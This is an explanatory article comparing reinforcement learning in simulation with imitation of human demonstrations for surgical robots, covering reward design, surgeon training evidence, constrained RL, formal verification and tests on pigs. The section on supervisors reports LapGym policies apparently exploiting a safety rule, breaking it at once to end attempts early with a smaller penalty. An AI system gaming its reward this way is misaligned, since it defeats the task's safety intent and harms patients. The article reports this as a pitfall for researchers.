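# Learning by trial in simulation or from human demonstration: how machines are trained for surgery and other high-stakes tasks

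## What separates learning from simulated trials from learning from demonstrations?

In robot learning for surgery, researchers try to train a surgical robot to perform a skill, whereas older methods required an engineer to program each movement. There are two main approaches. In one, a program attempts a task many thousands of times in simulation and receives a score for what it does. In the other, a person performs the task while a computer records the camera images and the movements, and a program learns to reproduce the movements. Both produce a policy, a learned rule that turns what the machine observes into its next action. Researchers use related methods elsewhere in medicine, for example to choose drug doses in intensive care.

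Retraction, a small surgical task, shows the difference. Surgeons often have to grasp a flap of tissue and lift it to expose what lies underneath to the camera. In cancer surgery, this lets them separate diseased lymphatic tissue from large blood vessels, and they must pull firmly enough to allow cutting without tearing anything.

### Lifting the flap by trial

Scheikl, Tagliabue and colleagues (2024), in *Sim-To-Real Transfer for Visual Reinforcement Learning of Deformable Object Manipulation*, trained a policy for this task in a simulator. The simulator represents the flap as a mesh of small elastic elements and calculates how the mesh moves when a gripper pulls on it. Each episode, or attempt at the task, begins with the gripper at a random position above the tissue. At every step, the policy receives the four most recent camera images and outputs a small movement. If the gripper gets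 within 3 mm of a chosen grasping point and below the tissue surface, the simulator attaches the tissue to the gripper. The episode succeeds when the gripper comes within 3 mm of a chosen end point, and it stops after 1,000 steps if the gripper hasn't succeeded by then.

A reward is a number that measures how good a result or a step was. Here the program subtracts a small amount at every step, in proportion to the gripper's distance from its current target. Given the size of the workspace, it subtracts about 0.2 at 50 mm. It adds 1 for a successful grasp and 1 for a completed lift, and subtracts more when the gripper bumps into the tissue or a move would take it outside the workspace.

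These numbers must be chosen carefully. Once the gripper holds the tissue, the target becomes the end point of the lift, which is still far away, so the penalty per step jumps. Leaving aside the one-off bonuses, a policy could score better by hovering beside the tissue than by grasping it. Scheikl and colleagues prevented this with a constant penalty throughout the grasping phase, equal to 1.2 times the penalty at the start of the lift.

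At first the policy moved the gripper more or less at random. Eight copies of the simulation ran side by side, and the program updated the policy after every 128 steps in each copy. A second network estimated how much reward usually followed from a given situation. The update made an action more probable in similar situations if it led to more reward than the estimate, and less probable if it led to less. The program repeated this cycle nearly 10,000 times, for a total of 10 million steps. The policy could grasp after about 200,000 steps and perform the whole task after about 2 million. This method is called reinforcement learning, which means learning a policy that collects as much reward as possible, usually by trying actions and observing the results.

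The policy succeeded every time in simulation by the end of training. On a real robot, with a silicone sheet in place of tissue, it succeeded from 16 of 32 starting positions.

### Lifting the flap by copying

Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT)*, taught a robot a similar lift without any reward. One person lifted the corner of a rubber pad 224 times by teleoperation, moving a real surgical robot's instruments from a console that also recorded the motion. For each moment, the computer stored an observation made up of four images, two from the surgical camera and two from small cameras on the instruments. It also stored an action, which was the position to which the operator was steering each instrument.

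Training then resembles fitting a curve to data. The program feeds a neural network the images from one moment in the recordings, compares the movement the network predicts with the movement the operator made, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. The robot doesn't need to move during training. Afterwards, the network receives live images, the robot carries out the predicted movement, and the cycle repeats. Learning a policy from a demonstrator's recorded actions is called imitation learning. The version described here is the simplest, and is called behaviour cloning. It uses supervised learning to predict the action from the observation.

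The resulting policy lifted the pad in all 10 tests when the network predicted movements relative to the instrument's current position. When Kim and colleagues trained the network on the same recordings to predict absolute positions, the policy failed all 10, because the robot's joint sensors are too inaccurate for an absolute position to refer to the same place from one day to the next.

The policy that copied demonstrations succeeded in 10 of 10 attempts and the one trained in simulation in 16 of 32, but the tests differed too much to show that copying is the better method. The materials were different, Kim and colleagues used four camera views where Scheikl and colleagues used one, and the simulator-trained policy had no exposure to the real robot's mechanics before the test.

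### The two objectives

Richter, Orosco and Yip (2019), in *Open-Sourced Reinforcement Learning Environments for Surgical Robotics*, give both goals as formulas. In slightly simplified notation, reinforcement learning looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … + γⁿrₙ ]

Here r₀, r₁ and rₙ are the rewards at the first, second and last steps of the episode. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Scheikl and colleagues set it to 0.995, so a reward 200 steps away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. E is the expected value, the average over the episodes that could occur when policy π chooses the actions.

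Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that makes a different quantity as small as possible:

L(π) = Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ) − aᵢ‖²

At each recorded moment i, the demonstrator saw observation oᵢ and took action aᵢ, while π(oᵢ) is the action the policy would take on the same observation. The double bars denote the distance between the two actions. The program squares this distance, and Σ means that it adds up the squares over all recorded moments.

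Many researchers write the cloning objective as a likelihood instead. The policy then assigns a probability to every possible action, and training maximises Σᵢ log π(aᵢ | oᵢ), where π(aᵢ | oᵢ) is the probability (or probability density, for continuous movements) of the demonstrator's action after observation oᵢ. If the policy's probabilities form a bell curve of fixed width around its predicted action, the two versions have the same solution, because the logarithm of a bell curve is a constant minus a multiple of the squared distance. With a more flexible distribution, the solutions can differ when demonstrators disagree. Suppose half of them pass an obstacle 10 mm to the left and half 10 mm to the right. The squared error is smallest for a path straight through the middle, which no demonstrator took. A policy that can put separate peaks of probability on left and right avoids this.

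The formulas also cover different situations. J averages over the episodes that the policy itself produces, including the results of its own mistakes, while L covers only moments that the demonstrator reached. A cloned policy can therefore score very well on L without having learned anything about what to do after a mistake that the demonstrator never made.

### What each signal contains

A reward measures how good a result was and leaves the learner to discover what to do. How hard that is depends on the reward. Richter and colleagues used a simple reward of −1 for every step until the target is within 3 mm of its goal, and 0 after that. In an episode of 100 steps, a miss of 4 mm and a miss of 2 cm both total −100. Their harder task was to pick up an object and carry it to a goal. Random movements almost never achieve this, so nearly every early episode gets the same score, and the program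 has no better attempts to learn from. They solved this by generating successful demonstrations in the simulator and adding the cloning objective to the reinforcement learning one.

A demonstration, by contrast, contains the action but not the reason for it. A surgeon may approach the flap from the left because a vessel lies on the right, or out of habit, and the recorded movement can be identical in both cases. The recording therefore doesn't show which parts of the movement the robot should keep when the anatomy changes. A 2 mm deviation beside an artery also adds as much to the squared error L as one in empty space, although the first could injure the patient. A reward can distinguish the two cases, but only if the person who wrote it accounted for the artery.

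Human teachers also give feedback that falls between a reward and a demonstration. A supervisor who marks an attempt 2 out of 5 for tissue handling gives something close to a reward but also points to a particular fault. The trainee still has to find the better movement. With a correction, the teacher also indicates how to change what the learner has just done. The surgical robot in *SRT-H* (Kim et al., 2025) can take spoken corrections, such as an instruction to move its left arm slightly, according to Healthcare in Europe's *Robotic surgery performed on a realistic model of a gallbladder*.

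### Two choices that usually come as a pair

"Trial in simulation" and "demonstration by a surgeon" each combine two choices. The first is where the experience comes from, a simulator or the real world. The second is what the learner gets from it, a measure of the outcome or an action to copy. Researchers can make these choices separately, and all four combinations exist.

*SuFIA-BC* (Moghani, Nelson and colleagues, 2025), for instance, trained policies to imitate human demonstrations recorded in simulation. A person used virtual-reality controllers to steer a simulated robot through 50 demonstrations of each of several tasks. On tissue retraction, the policies succeeded in 98% of 50 trials with one camera and in 100% with more than one. Handing a needle from one arm to the other was much harder, with success between 14% and 58% depending on the design. All these trials also took place in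 the simulator, and a red marker showed the policy where to grasp the tissue, so the retraction results don't show how well the policies would work on real tissue. In *SimRetract* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a scripted program rather than a person produced the simulated demonstrations.

| | Learner receives outcomes | Learner receives actions to copy |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated experience | Scheikl and colleagues: retraction learned by trial and reward | Moghani and colleagues: retraction copied from 50 demonstrations in a simulator |
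| Real experience | Drug dosing learned from intensive-care records, with the patient's survival as the reward | Kim and colleagues: tissue lift copied from 224 demonstrations on a real robot |

Learning from real-world outcomes is easiest where records already exist. The intensive-care records contain the doses doctors chose and whether patients survived, so the learner does not have to treat anyone. A robot that gathers its own outcomes, however, has to act on real material. Scheikl and colleagues cite a method from *Autonomous Tissue Manipulation via Surgical Robot Using Learning Based Model Predictive Control* (Shin, Ferguson and colleagues, 2019) as requiring training on the real robot. Shin and colleagues warned that exploration can be slow and dangerous when a robot has no prior knowledge, and they advised against learning from scratch this way in clinical settings.

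Projects can also fall between these categories. Pore, Tagliabue and colleagues (2021), in *Learning from Demonstrations for Autonomous Soft-tissue Retraction*, recorded demonstrations on a real robot's console and then trained their system in a simulator. Even Scheikl and colleagues needed more than two hours of real camera footage to make their simulated images look real.

The choice between rewards and demonstrations carries different risks from the choice between simulated and real data, so an argument about safety should treat them separately. A policy trained in a simulator may fail on real tissue whether it learned from rewards or from demonstrations. Cloning a demonstrator may produce a policy that fails to recover from its own mistakes, even if the demonstrator worked on a real patient. Someone who says that imitation is safer than trial and error may be comparing real data with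 simulated data, but demonstrations can also be recorded in a simulator.

### Surgical robots and where researchers test them

Most of this research concerns minimally invasive surgery, in which the surgeon works through small incisions with long, thin instruments and a camera called an endoscope. When performed in the abdomen, it is called laparoscopy. In the robotic version, mechanical arms hold the instruments and the surgeon controls them from a console. The best-known of these robots is Intuitive Surgical's da Vinci. By 2021, according to Kim and colleagues, surgeons had performed more than 10 million operations with 6,500 of these machines.

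Teleoperation suits imitation learning because the console already turns every hand movement into digital commands that a computer can store. Ordinary hand-held instruments produce no such record, but *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* (2026) describes a small logging device that surgeons attach to them.

The da Vinci Research Kit (dVRK) is a laboratory version of the da Vinci that combines its hardware with open controllers and software that researchers can program. A typical set-up has a console, an arm for the endoscope and two arms for instruments. Richter and colleagues counted more than 40 kits in an international network in 2019. They used one in their own work, as did Scheikl and colleagues and Kim and colleagues. The shared platform makes results easier to compare, but much of the field has therefore studied one ageing mechanism with known faults, including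 position errors of up to 5 cm.

Test results are hard to interpret without knowing what material the robot worked on. A phantom is an artificial model, such as the silicone sheet or the rubber pad. Ex vivo tests use tissue removed from the body or from a cadaver, such as a pig's gallbladder. In vivo tests take place in a living animal or person, where tissue bleeds and moves with the breath. In *Human-Robot collaboration in surgery*, Colan, Davila and colleagues (2025) reviewed 32 studies of robots that assist a surgeon. Of these, 62% used phantoms, 19% simulation and 19% ex vivo tissue, which leaves none in vivo. The dVRK was the robot in 53% of the studies.

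Other researchers have tested robots in live animals. Kim and colleagues note that by 2024 a robot using a method designed for that one task had stitched intestine together in a living pig. *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution* also cites in vivo tests of simulator-trained policies on assisting tasks. In the paper's own experiment, a policy trained by imitation on 849 demonstrations in living animals shared control with a surgeon and completed the removal of the appendix in three of four live rabbits. Earlier training on ex vivo tissue changed none of the policy's decisions in vivo. Four rabbits is a small sample, but the finding is a reason to be careful about using bench results to predict performance in living patients.

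### The scale of surgical autonomy

How a robot learned is a separate question from how much it does alone. Many researchers rate autonomy on a scale from 0 to 5, which Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) proposed in *Medical robotics* and modeled on the levels for self-driving cars. Some examples below come from two later reviews, *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* by Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) and, for dentistry, *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer-Assisted Implant Surgery*.

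| Level | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | The robot follows the surgeon's commands | A teleoperated robot, even if it scales down the surgeon's hand movements |
| 1, robot assistance | The surgeon keeps continuous control while the robot guides or restrains the motion | A dental robot that keeps the drill on course while the dentist holds it |
| 2, task autonomy | The surgeon starts a specific task, and the robot performs it under watch | The surgeon marks where a row of stitches should go, and the robot sews |
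| 3, conditional autonomy | The robot proposes a plan, and a person selects or approves it | TSolution One, which plans a bone cut for the individual patient and then mills the bone |
| 4, high autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | A "robotic resident" that operates under an attending surgeon (hypothetical) |
| 5, full autonomy | The robot needs no human | A "robotic surgeon" capable of everything a general surgeon does (hypothetical) |

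Lee and colleagues examined the 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration cleared between 2015 and 2023, including new versions of older machines. They placed 42 at Level 1, four at Level 2, three at Level 3 and none higher. Their version of the scale starts at 1, so they rate a da Vinci under the surgeon's full control as Level 1, while Yang and colleagues rate it as Level 0.

The levels describe how work is divided between surgeon and robot, regardless of how the robot was trained. Manufacturers reported machine learning to the FDA for only two of the 49 robots, which used it for functions such as camera control and measurement. A robot can therefore reach Level 3 with conventional programming. Lifting a flap at the surgeon's request is a Level 2 task whether the robot learned it from rewards or from recordings.

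## How do surgeons learn on patients, and why can a trial-and-error machine not do the same?

Surgeons learn much of what they do on real patients, in stages. A trainee, called a resident in American hospitals, first watches operations and then assists by holding the camera or pulling tissue aside. Next the resident performs parts of operations under an attending, a fully qualified surgeon who is responsible for the patient and can take over at any time. As the resident improves, the parts get longer and the attending supervises less closely, until the resident can operate alone.

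Gallbladder removal is a common training operation. The surgeon cuts the duct and artery that connect the gallbladder to the rest of the body, then peels it off the liver. Cutting the duct is the dangerous part, because the main bile duct is close by and looks much like the gallbladder's own duct, so an attending can do this part and leave the peeling to a junior resident.

### How supervisors grade a trainee

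An examiner using the Objective Structured Assessment of Technical Skills (OSATS) rates how well a trainee operated, giving a mark from 1 to 5 on items such as respect for tissue, economy of movement and handling of instruments. The Zwisch scale records how much help the trainee needed. At its lowest level, "show and tell", the attending surgeon performs and explains the main steps. The higher levels are active help, passive help and supervision only. A trainee can earn good OSATS marks in an operation where the attending directed every move, so a skill rating alone doesn't show whether the trainee is ready to work without help.

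An entrustable professional activity (EPA) is a unit of a surgeon's ordinary work that a supervisor can observe and hand over to a trainee, such as the care of a patient with gallbladder disease. The American Board of Surgery's *Entrustable Professional Activities (EPAs)* lists 18 core activities for general surgery, where residency programmes began using them in July 2023. Supervisors rate how far they would trust the trainee with the same problem in future, according to the board's *ABS GS EPA Speakers Bureau Grand Rounds* (2024). The possible ratings are limited participation, direct supervision, indirect supervision, practice ready, and able to teach others.

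The American Board of Surgery (2023) also describes what supervisors should look for as trainees learn to remove gallbladders. A beginner can describe the anatomy but has difficulty coordinating both hands. A more advanced trainee can explain the "critical view of safety" but can't reliably achieve it. To get this view, the surgeon clears away enough tissue to be sure which duct and artery to cut. A practice-ready surgeon can do the operation in nearly all patients and recognises when to depart from the plan.

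### Practice in a simulator

Residents also practise away from patients. In *Virtual Reality Training Improves Operating Room Performance* (2002), Seymour, Gallagher and colleagues tested whether this helps in a real operation. They randomly assigned 16 Yale residents to two groups of eight. Both groups received standard training, and one also trained on a virtual-reality simulator. Residents using the simulator, which looked nothing like a gallbladder, positioned a sphere inside a virtual cube and burned it with a hook-shaped instrument. Four experienced surgeons set the target scores, and residents practised until they reached those scores with both hands twice in a row. This took three to eight sessions of about an hour.

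Each of the 16 residents then removed a real patient's gallbladder from the liver. Neither the attendings nor the two surgeons who scored the videos knew which residents had used the simulator. For each minute of video, the scorers noted which of eight defined errors had occurred. Residents with simulator training averaged 1.19 errors per operation, and those without it averaged 7.38. The group without simulator training injured the gallbladder five times and burned the wrong tissue five times, while the trained group made each of these errors once. Attendings took over six times, always from residents without simulator training. The trained residents were also 29% faster, although with so few participants this difference wasn't statistically significant.

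An error in this trial was a departure from good technique, which could be as minor as a minute without progress, so a sixfold difference in errors doesn't imply a sixfold difference in injuries. Some of the benefit may have come from an instructor's coaching on avoiding errors, which only the simulator group received.

Later research shows that simulators improve measured skill, but there is much less evidence on whether patients benefit. *Effectiveness and implementation of simulation training in obstetric and gynecological surgery education*, a 2026 meta-analysis, pooled 30 randomised trials with 1,247 participants. Simulator training raised skill scores by 0.82 standard deviations, which would put the average trained participant above about 79% of the untrained. Only three of the trials reported any outcome for patients. *Simulation-Based Training Tools for Cleft Lip Repair* found 24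 publications, none of which showed that skills carried over to real operations.

How well simulator skills transfer also seems to vary between tasks. *Effectiveness of Simulation-Based Training in Urology* cites one study in which simulator scores predicted how well surgeons joined the bladder to the urethra after removing the prostate, and another in which scores did not correlate significantly with results in pig kidney operations. In colonoscopy, simulator-trained doctors started out better, but their advantage had disappeared after about 30 procedures, according to *Comparative validation of a cost-effective in-house 3D-printed LLETZ simulator*. Even a temporary advantage is worth having, because beginners are most likely to hurt patients during those early procedures.

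### Practice on patients

Surgeons continue to improve long after they qualify. In *The surgical learning curve for prostate cancer control after radical prostatectomy*, Vickers, Bianco and colleagues (2007) studied 7,765 men with prostate cancer whose prostates were removed by one of 72 surgeons at four American centres. They defined recurrence as a blood level of prostate-specific antigen above 0.4 ng/mL, followed by a higher reading at a later test. After adjustment for differences in the patients' tumours, the predicted risk of recurrence within five years was 17.9% if the surgeon had done 10 such operations before and 10.7% if the surgeon had done 250. Improvement began to level off at around 250 operations.

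The study shows that results improve with experience, but it does not show which feedback the surgeons learned from. Cancer can recur years after an operation, when the surgeon has already done many more, so much of the learning probably comes from faster signals, such as bleeding during surgery or a pathologist's report of cancer at the edge of the removed tissue. These signals are outcomes too, so surgeons do learn partly from something like a reward.

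Some patients do worse because their surgeon is still learning. About seven more men in every 100 had a recurrence when their surgeon had done 10 operations rather than 250. The medical profession accepts some added risk because the next generation would otherwise have no experienced surgeons, and because even a beginner's operation usually works.

### Why a beginner's patients are reasonably safe

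A new resident already has manual skills, knows the anatomy and understands that bleeding is bad, so surgeons don't need to cut a main bile duct to learn that it's a mistake. The American Board of Surgery expects even residents at the lowest level of entrustment to have the knowledge and basic skills of a new medical graduate.

However, skill gained elsewhere has to fit the new task. *The surgical learning curve for laparoscopic compared to open radical prostatectomy* (Vickers, Savage and colleagues, 2009) analysed 4,702 patients who had their prostate removed laparoscopically, through small incisions. Patients did worse if their surgeon had previously done open operations, through a large incision. For a typical patient whose surgeon had done 100 laparoscopic operations, the five-year risk of recurrence was 20.1% if the surgeon had earlier done open ones and 7.8% if not. Vickers and colleagues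 suggest that surgeons with open experience may have relied on a mental picture of the anatomy that didn't quite match the view through the camera. The study covered only 29 surgeons, so a few individuals could account for much of the difference, but it is a reason not to assume that skill at one task makes a learner safe at a similar one.

A reinforcement learner that starts from scratch has no competence to transfer. Its first movements are more or less random, and it finds out which ones are harmful by making them. The update rule from the tissue-flap example shows why. In simplified form, it is

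Δθ ∝ A(o, a) · ∇ log π(a | o)

Here Δθ is the change to the adjustable numbers in the policy's network, A(o, a) is how much better or worse the result was than expected, and the last term is the direction of change that raises the probability of action a. The action a must be one the policy took, so the policy can learn to avoid an untried action only if the network happens to treat that action like one that went badly.

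### How many attempts

The number of attempts matters as well as their quality. In *LapGym* (Scheikl, Gyenes and colleagues, 2023), a set of simulated surgical exercises, each training run could last up to 10 million steps, each representing 0.1 seconds, for a total of about 278 hours of operating time. In one exercise, the policy has to pull tissue until a marked point on it lines up with a target. Each attempt lasts at most 500 steps, or 50 seconds, so a full-length run contains at least 20,000 attempts.

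The policy needs fewer hours of practice than a surgeon but far more attempts. If a prostate operation takes three hours, a surgeon's 250 operations take 750 hours, compared with 278 for the policy. Each of the surgeon's operations is complete and treats a patient, while the policy spends its hours on 20,000 attempts to move one piece of tissue. If each patient provided one attempt, training would take 20,000 patients. If only 1% of attempts tore a blood vessel, which is probably optimistic for a policy that starts with random movements, training would injure 200 people.

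More efficient algorithms could reduce the number of attempts. With a hundredfold improvement, the policy would need 200, which is within the range of a surgeon's training. But it would still learn only one small part of an operation, and the first of those attempts would be random.

### Could a supervisor prevent the harm?

An attending can protect a resident's patient because residents make serious errors only occasionally. In the Yale trial, even the residents without simulator training had to hand the instruments to the attending only six times in eight operations. If a policy moved at random, the attending would have to take over almost immediately in nearly every attempt and do the operation, so the policy would gain little experience.

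Stopping the attempt also changes what the policy learns. If the attending intervenes before the instrument tears anything, the reward doesn't reflect any injury. The programmer could subtract a penalty for each takeover, but this can backfire. In early experiments with LapGym, Scheikl and colleagues found that training was more likely to fail when an attempt ended as soon as the policy broke a safety rule. They suspect that the policy was exploiting the rule. Suppose the policy loses 0.2 points at every step until it finishes the task. If it can't yet do the task, it loses 100 points over 500 steps, but it loses only about 10 if it breaks the rule at once and takes a 10-point penalty that ends the attempt.

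### Can exploration be made safe?

Researchers have tried several ways to make trial and error less dangerous. The simplest is to penalise unsafe behaviour in the reward. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction* (2021), Pore, Corsi and colleagues simulated a kidney operation in which a robot lifts fat to expose a tumour. They defined a safe workspace for the instrument, away from hard structures such as the ribs and spine. The program subtracted 1 from the reward whenever the instrument left this space or the robot's arm touched an organ.

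A penalty puts a price on collisions, and it's hard to know the right price in advance. If it's too low, the policy may accept collisions in exchange for a faster lift. If it's too high, the policy may avoid the tissue altogether and never learn the task. Constrained reinforcement learning instead lets the programmer set a limit on the amount of unsafe behaviour:

maximise J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d

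J_R is the expected total reward, as before. J_C is the expected total cost, where cost is a separate measure of unsafe behaviour, and d is the limit on J_C. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning and Formal Verification for Safe Colonoscopy Navigation* (Corsi, Marzari and colleagues, 2023) used this method to steer a simulated camera capsule through a colon. Each step in which the capsule touched the wall had a cost of 1, and the limit was 500.

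To enforce the limit, the program maximises J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d), where λ is a penalty weight that it adjusts during training. While the average contact with the wall, J_C(π), is above the limit d, the program raises λ, so contact is penalised more heavily. When the average falls below the limit, the program lowers λ, though never below zero. The programmer chooses how much contact is acceptable, and the program finds a λ that keeps contact within that limit.

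But the limit applies to an average. If nine journeys through the colon involve 50 contacts each and the tenth involves 4,500, the average is 495 and the policy meets the limit. The low counts on the other nine journeys would not protect the patient on the tenth. The limit also treats all contact alike, so a light one-second touch counts as much as a dangerous one-second push.

### Proving that a policy avoids certain actions

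Good average results can hide a disastrous failure, so both groups added formal verification, which uses mathematics to check a policy's behaviour over an entire range of inputs. In ordinary testing, researchers run the policy many times and count the failures, so they can miss a rare one. A verification program searches for any input in the range that would make the policy choose a forbidden action. If it can prove that none exists, the policy will not choose that action for any input in the range, including those that were never tested.

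To make this practical, Corsi and colleagues reduced each camera image to a grid of just 16 brightness values. The policy had five possible actions: steer up, down, left or right, or go straight. The colon wall looks bright when the camera is close to it, so they wrote four rules, one for each side of the image. For example, if the top row is very bright, the policy must not steer up.

Corsi and colleagues trained 5,000 policies and checked the best 300 from each method. All the policies could get through the colon, but the 300 trained without a safety constraint all broke the rule about steering up. In one ordinary policy, changing a single brightness value by 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1, made it switch from a safe action to a forbidden one. Of the 300 trained with the constraint, 221 broke the steering rule and three satisfied all four rules. The constraint clearly helped, but most of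 the assurance came from checking the policies and rejecting the 297 that still failed.

Pore and colleagues used verification to measure how much of the input range led to forbidden movements. Their program divided the range into small regions and calculated the possible outputs for each. If the result for a region was inconclusive, the program divided it further. Policies with the collision penalty violated the rules in 3.07% of the range on average, compared with 27.02% for policies without it. Both kinds exposed the tumour almost equally well. On the side of the spine, however, the safer policy still violated the rule in 24.4% of the range.

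Pore and colleagues describe this percentage as an upper bound on the probability of a violation. That would be true if the robot were equally likely to meet every situation in the range, but real operations may bring it into the unsafe regions more often or less often. In 1,000 simulated episodes, the policy rarely entered those regions.

### What the proofs assume

A proof covers only the rule the researchers wrote. Corsi and colleagues counted a row of the image as bright above 0.8 and clear below 0.6, so the proof doesn't cover a row with brightness 0.7. The rules also assume that brightness shows where the wall is. Fluid or a polyp could change the image, and the researchers left both for later work. Pore and colleagues assumed the robot knows the positions of the organs and the tumour from scans taken before the operation, and ignored collisions with soft tissue near the target. Both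 groups worked only in simulation.

These methods also make the finished policy safer, but the policy is still unsafe while it learns. In Corsi and colleagues' experiment, the average cost fell below the limit only after about 300 episodes, which on patients would mean about 300 colonoscopies. The penalised policy in the kidney simulation needed about 1.6 million steps (800 rounds of 2,000) to learn the whole task. Halfway through training, it violated the rules in 39.31% of the input range, compared with 27.02% for the fully trained policy without a penalty.

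To protect a patient during training, safety limits would have to work from the robot's first movement. Pore and colleagues planned to run their verification during an operation, so that it could block a dangerous action before the robot carried it out. Such a filter could let a robot explore within fixed limits. These would have to cover force as well as position, because an instrument can stay inside its workspace and still tear tissue by pulling too hard. Strict limits would also leave the robot less to discover by trial.

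The case against trial and error on patients therefore applies to a learner that starts with no competence and may try anything. It is much weaker against a robot that already performs well and makes small adjustments within set limits, though someone would first have to show that those limits are correct. It does not apply to trials in a simulator, where 20,000 clumsy attempts injure nobody. An objection to simulator training has to be about how the finished policy behaves on real tissue.

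## What has trial and error in simulation achieved, and what is lost on the way to the patient?

Researchers have used trial and error in simulation to train robot control policies for short assisting jobs, such as picking up gauze and pulling tissue aside. In 2025 a group in Hong Kong reported testing such policies in a living pig. But a policy often does worse on real material than in the simulator, a loss known as the sim-to-real gap. The tissue-flap policy from Scheikl and colleagues, for instance, failed half the time on the real robot, even though the test used a silicone sheet, which doesn't bleed.

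### Rewards and updates in a surgical simulator

In one of the 12 exercises in LapGym, Scheikl and colleagues simulate part of a gallbladder removal. The gallbladder is already partly detached from the liver. A grasper has to grip the end of the gallbladder and pull until a marker comes into view. A second instrument, an electrically heated hook, then has to touch the marker and switch on to cut.

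The reward at each step is a weighted sum:

r = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + … + wₙψₙ

Each ψ is a feature of the current step, such as the distance from the hook to the marker, whether an instrument has hit something it shouldn't, or whether the task is complete. Each w is a weight that the programmer can change. Collisions and movements outside the workspace have negative weights.

The weights determine which route the policy learns. In an invented example, the distance term subtracts an average of 0.1 points per step. A direct route to the marker takes 40 steps but scrapes the liver during five of them, and a detour takes 60 steps without touching anything. Ignoring the discount factor, the direct route loses 4 points plus five contact penalties, and the detour loses 6. If the penalty is below 0.4 points per step of contact, the policy will learn the direct route even though it scrapes the liver.

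A programmer can avoid most of these choices by rewarding only success, but that brings back the problem that early attempts all score the same. The developers of SurRoL, another surgical simulator, addressed this with demonstrations and hindsight experience replay, as Lin, Li and Au note in *Visuomotor Grasping with World Models for Surgical Robots* (2025). In hindsight experience replay, the program takes a failed attempt and relabels the place where the object ended up as the goal. If the gripper was supposed to carry a needle to point A but left it at point B, the recording still shows how to reach B. With enough examples of reaching different points, the policy can learn to reach A as well.

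LapGym's baseline policies learned with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. PPO is an actor-critic method. The actor is the policy, and the critic is the second network, which estimates the reward to expect. Each round of training uses 1,024 steps, or about 100 seconds of simulated surgery. With so little data, an action can look good by luck, so PPO limits how far the policy moves in response. It maximises

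E[ min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A ) ]

As before, A measures how the result compares with the critic's estimate. The ratio ρ is the action's probability under the updated policy divided by its probability when the robot took it. The clip function raises any ratio below 1 − ε to 1 − ε and lowers any ratio above 1 + ε to 1 + ε.

Scheikl and colleagues start with ε at 0.1 and reduce it steadily to zero. Suppose that at the start of training, the policy chose an action with a probability of 20%. If the result was better than expected, raising that probability improves the objective only up to 22%, and if it was worse, lowering the probability helps only down to 18%. The program goes through the 1,024 steps four times in batches of 256, making 16 small adjustments, and then collects new data with the updated policy.

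Even in simulation, the results depended heavily on what the policy could observe. In the exercises that test spatial reasoning, policies that received exact positions from the simulator learned every task. Policies that worked from 64-by-64-pixel camera images reliably learned only to reach a large sphere with a 20 mm radius. They succeeded about 30% of the time at pushing one marked sphere with one instrument, and about 2% of the time when there were five spheres and two instruments. The policies could therefore learn the movements, but had difficulty extracting positions from images. A real robot has no simulator to supply exact positions, so much of the later work concerns how to get them from a camera.

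### How the simulators developed

dVRL, a 2019 simulator from Richter and colleagues, let a simulated da Vinci arm reach for points and move objects, but everything was rigid. It also didn't simulate a grip, and instead attached the object to the gripper when the gripper came close enough. A year later, UnityFlexML added soft tissue for a retraction task, but Nvidia has since discontinued the physics engine it relied on. SurRoL, from 2021, offered exercises such as picking up needles and moving blocks between pegs, again with rigid objects.

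LapGym, which followed in 2023, simulates tissue that deforms and can be cut. It represents organs as meshes, like the tissue flap, and cuts them by deleting the elements that the blade or hook touches. These calculations take time. Scheikl and colleagues stopped training runs at 48 hours, before some of the image-based runs had completed their 10 million steps.

Newer platforms such as Surgical Gym and ORBIT-Surgical run on graphics processors, which can simulate thousands of attempts at once. Shahid, Fatima and colleagues (2026) report in *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* that such platforms can generate experience 100 to 5,000 times faster than older ones. The developers of Surgical Gym claim up to 30 times faster training, which would cut a 48-hour run to about an hour and a half. This speed lets researchers try more rewards and scene variations,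 but it doesn't make the simulated tissue behave more like real tissue.

The older platforms are still in use. *SurgVLA-Bench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) uses SurRoL to evaluate vision-language-action models, large pretrained models that take images and an instruction and output robot motion. Its tasks range from single movements to complete simulated procedures.

### From a simulator to a living pig

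The most advanced test of simulator-trained policies in the body came from the Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK) and Cornerstone Robotics, a surgical robot maker. In a study published in *Science Robotics* in July 2025, Long and colleagues trained policies in the SurRoL simulator and ran them on real robots without further training, an approach called zero-shot transfer. They tested the policies on seven surgical training exercises, five assisting tasks on ex vivo animal tissue and three tasks in a live animal.

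CUHK's *Embodied Intelligence Platform for Surgical Robot Automation* describes a system with four parts. When the task is to pick up a piece of gauze, the visual parsing stage uses large pretrained vision models to find the gauze in the endoscope image and estimate how far away it is. Another trained network, the perceptual regressor, then converts this into a compact physical description of the scene. The paper presents this conversion as the step that makes transfer from simulation to a real robot possible. The policy needs only that description, so it doesn't have to handle the differences between simulated and real images.

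The policy, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses how to move towards the gauze. A visual-servoing controller handles precise positioning, using classical control, in which engineers write the rule themselves. It repeatedly measures the distance between instrument and target in the live image and moves the instrument to reduce it. This corrects for errors in the robot's position sensors, because the camera shows where the instrument actually is. Trial and error therefore produced only one of the four parts, and some of the system's precision comes from conventional engineering.

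The live-animal tasks were tissue retraction, gauze picking and blood vessel clipping, according to CUHK (2025). Yip Hon-chi, the surgeon who led the animal testing, said the system remained stable when the lighting and the tissue's appearance changed. The ex vivo tests used pig stomachs with two arteries preserved, and the in vivo test used a pig of about 30 kg, according to MedTech Spectrum's *Cornerstone Robotics Completes World's First Clinical Validation of Autonomous Surgery*. The robot worked in a supervised mode and had no sensors beyond its normal stereo endoscope.

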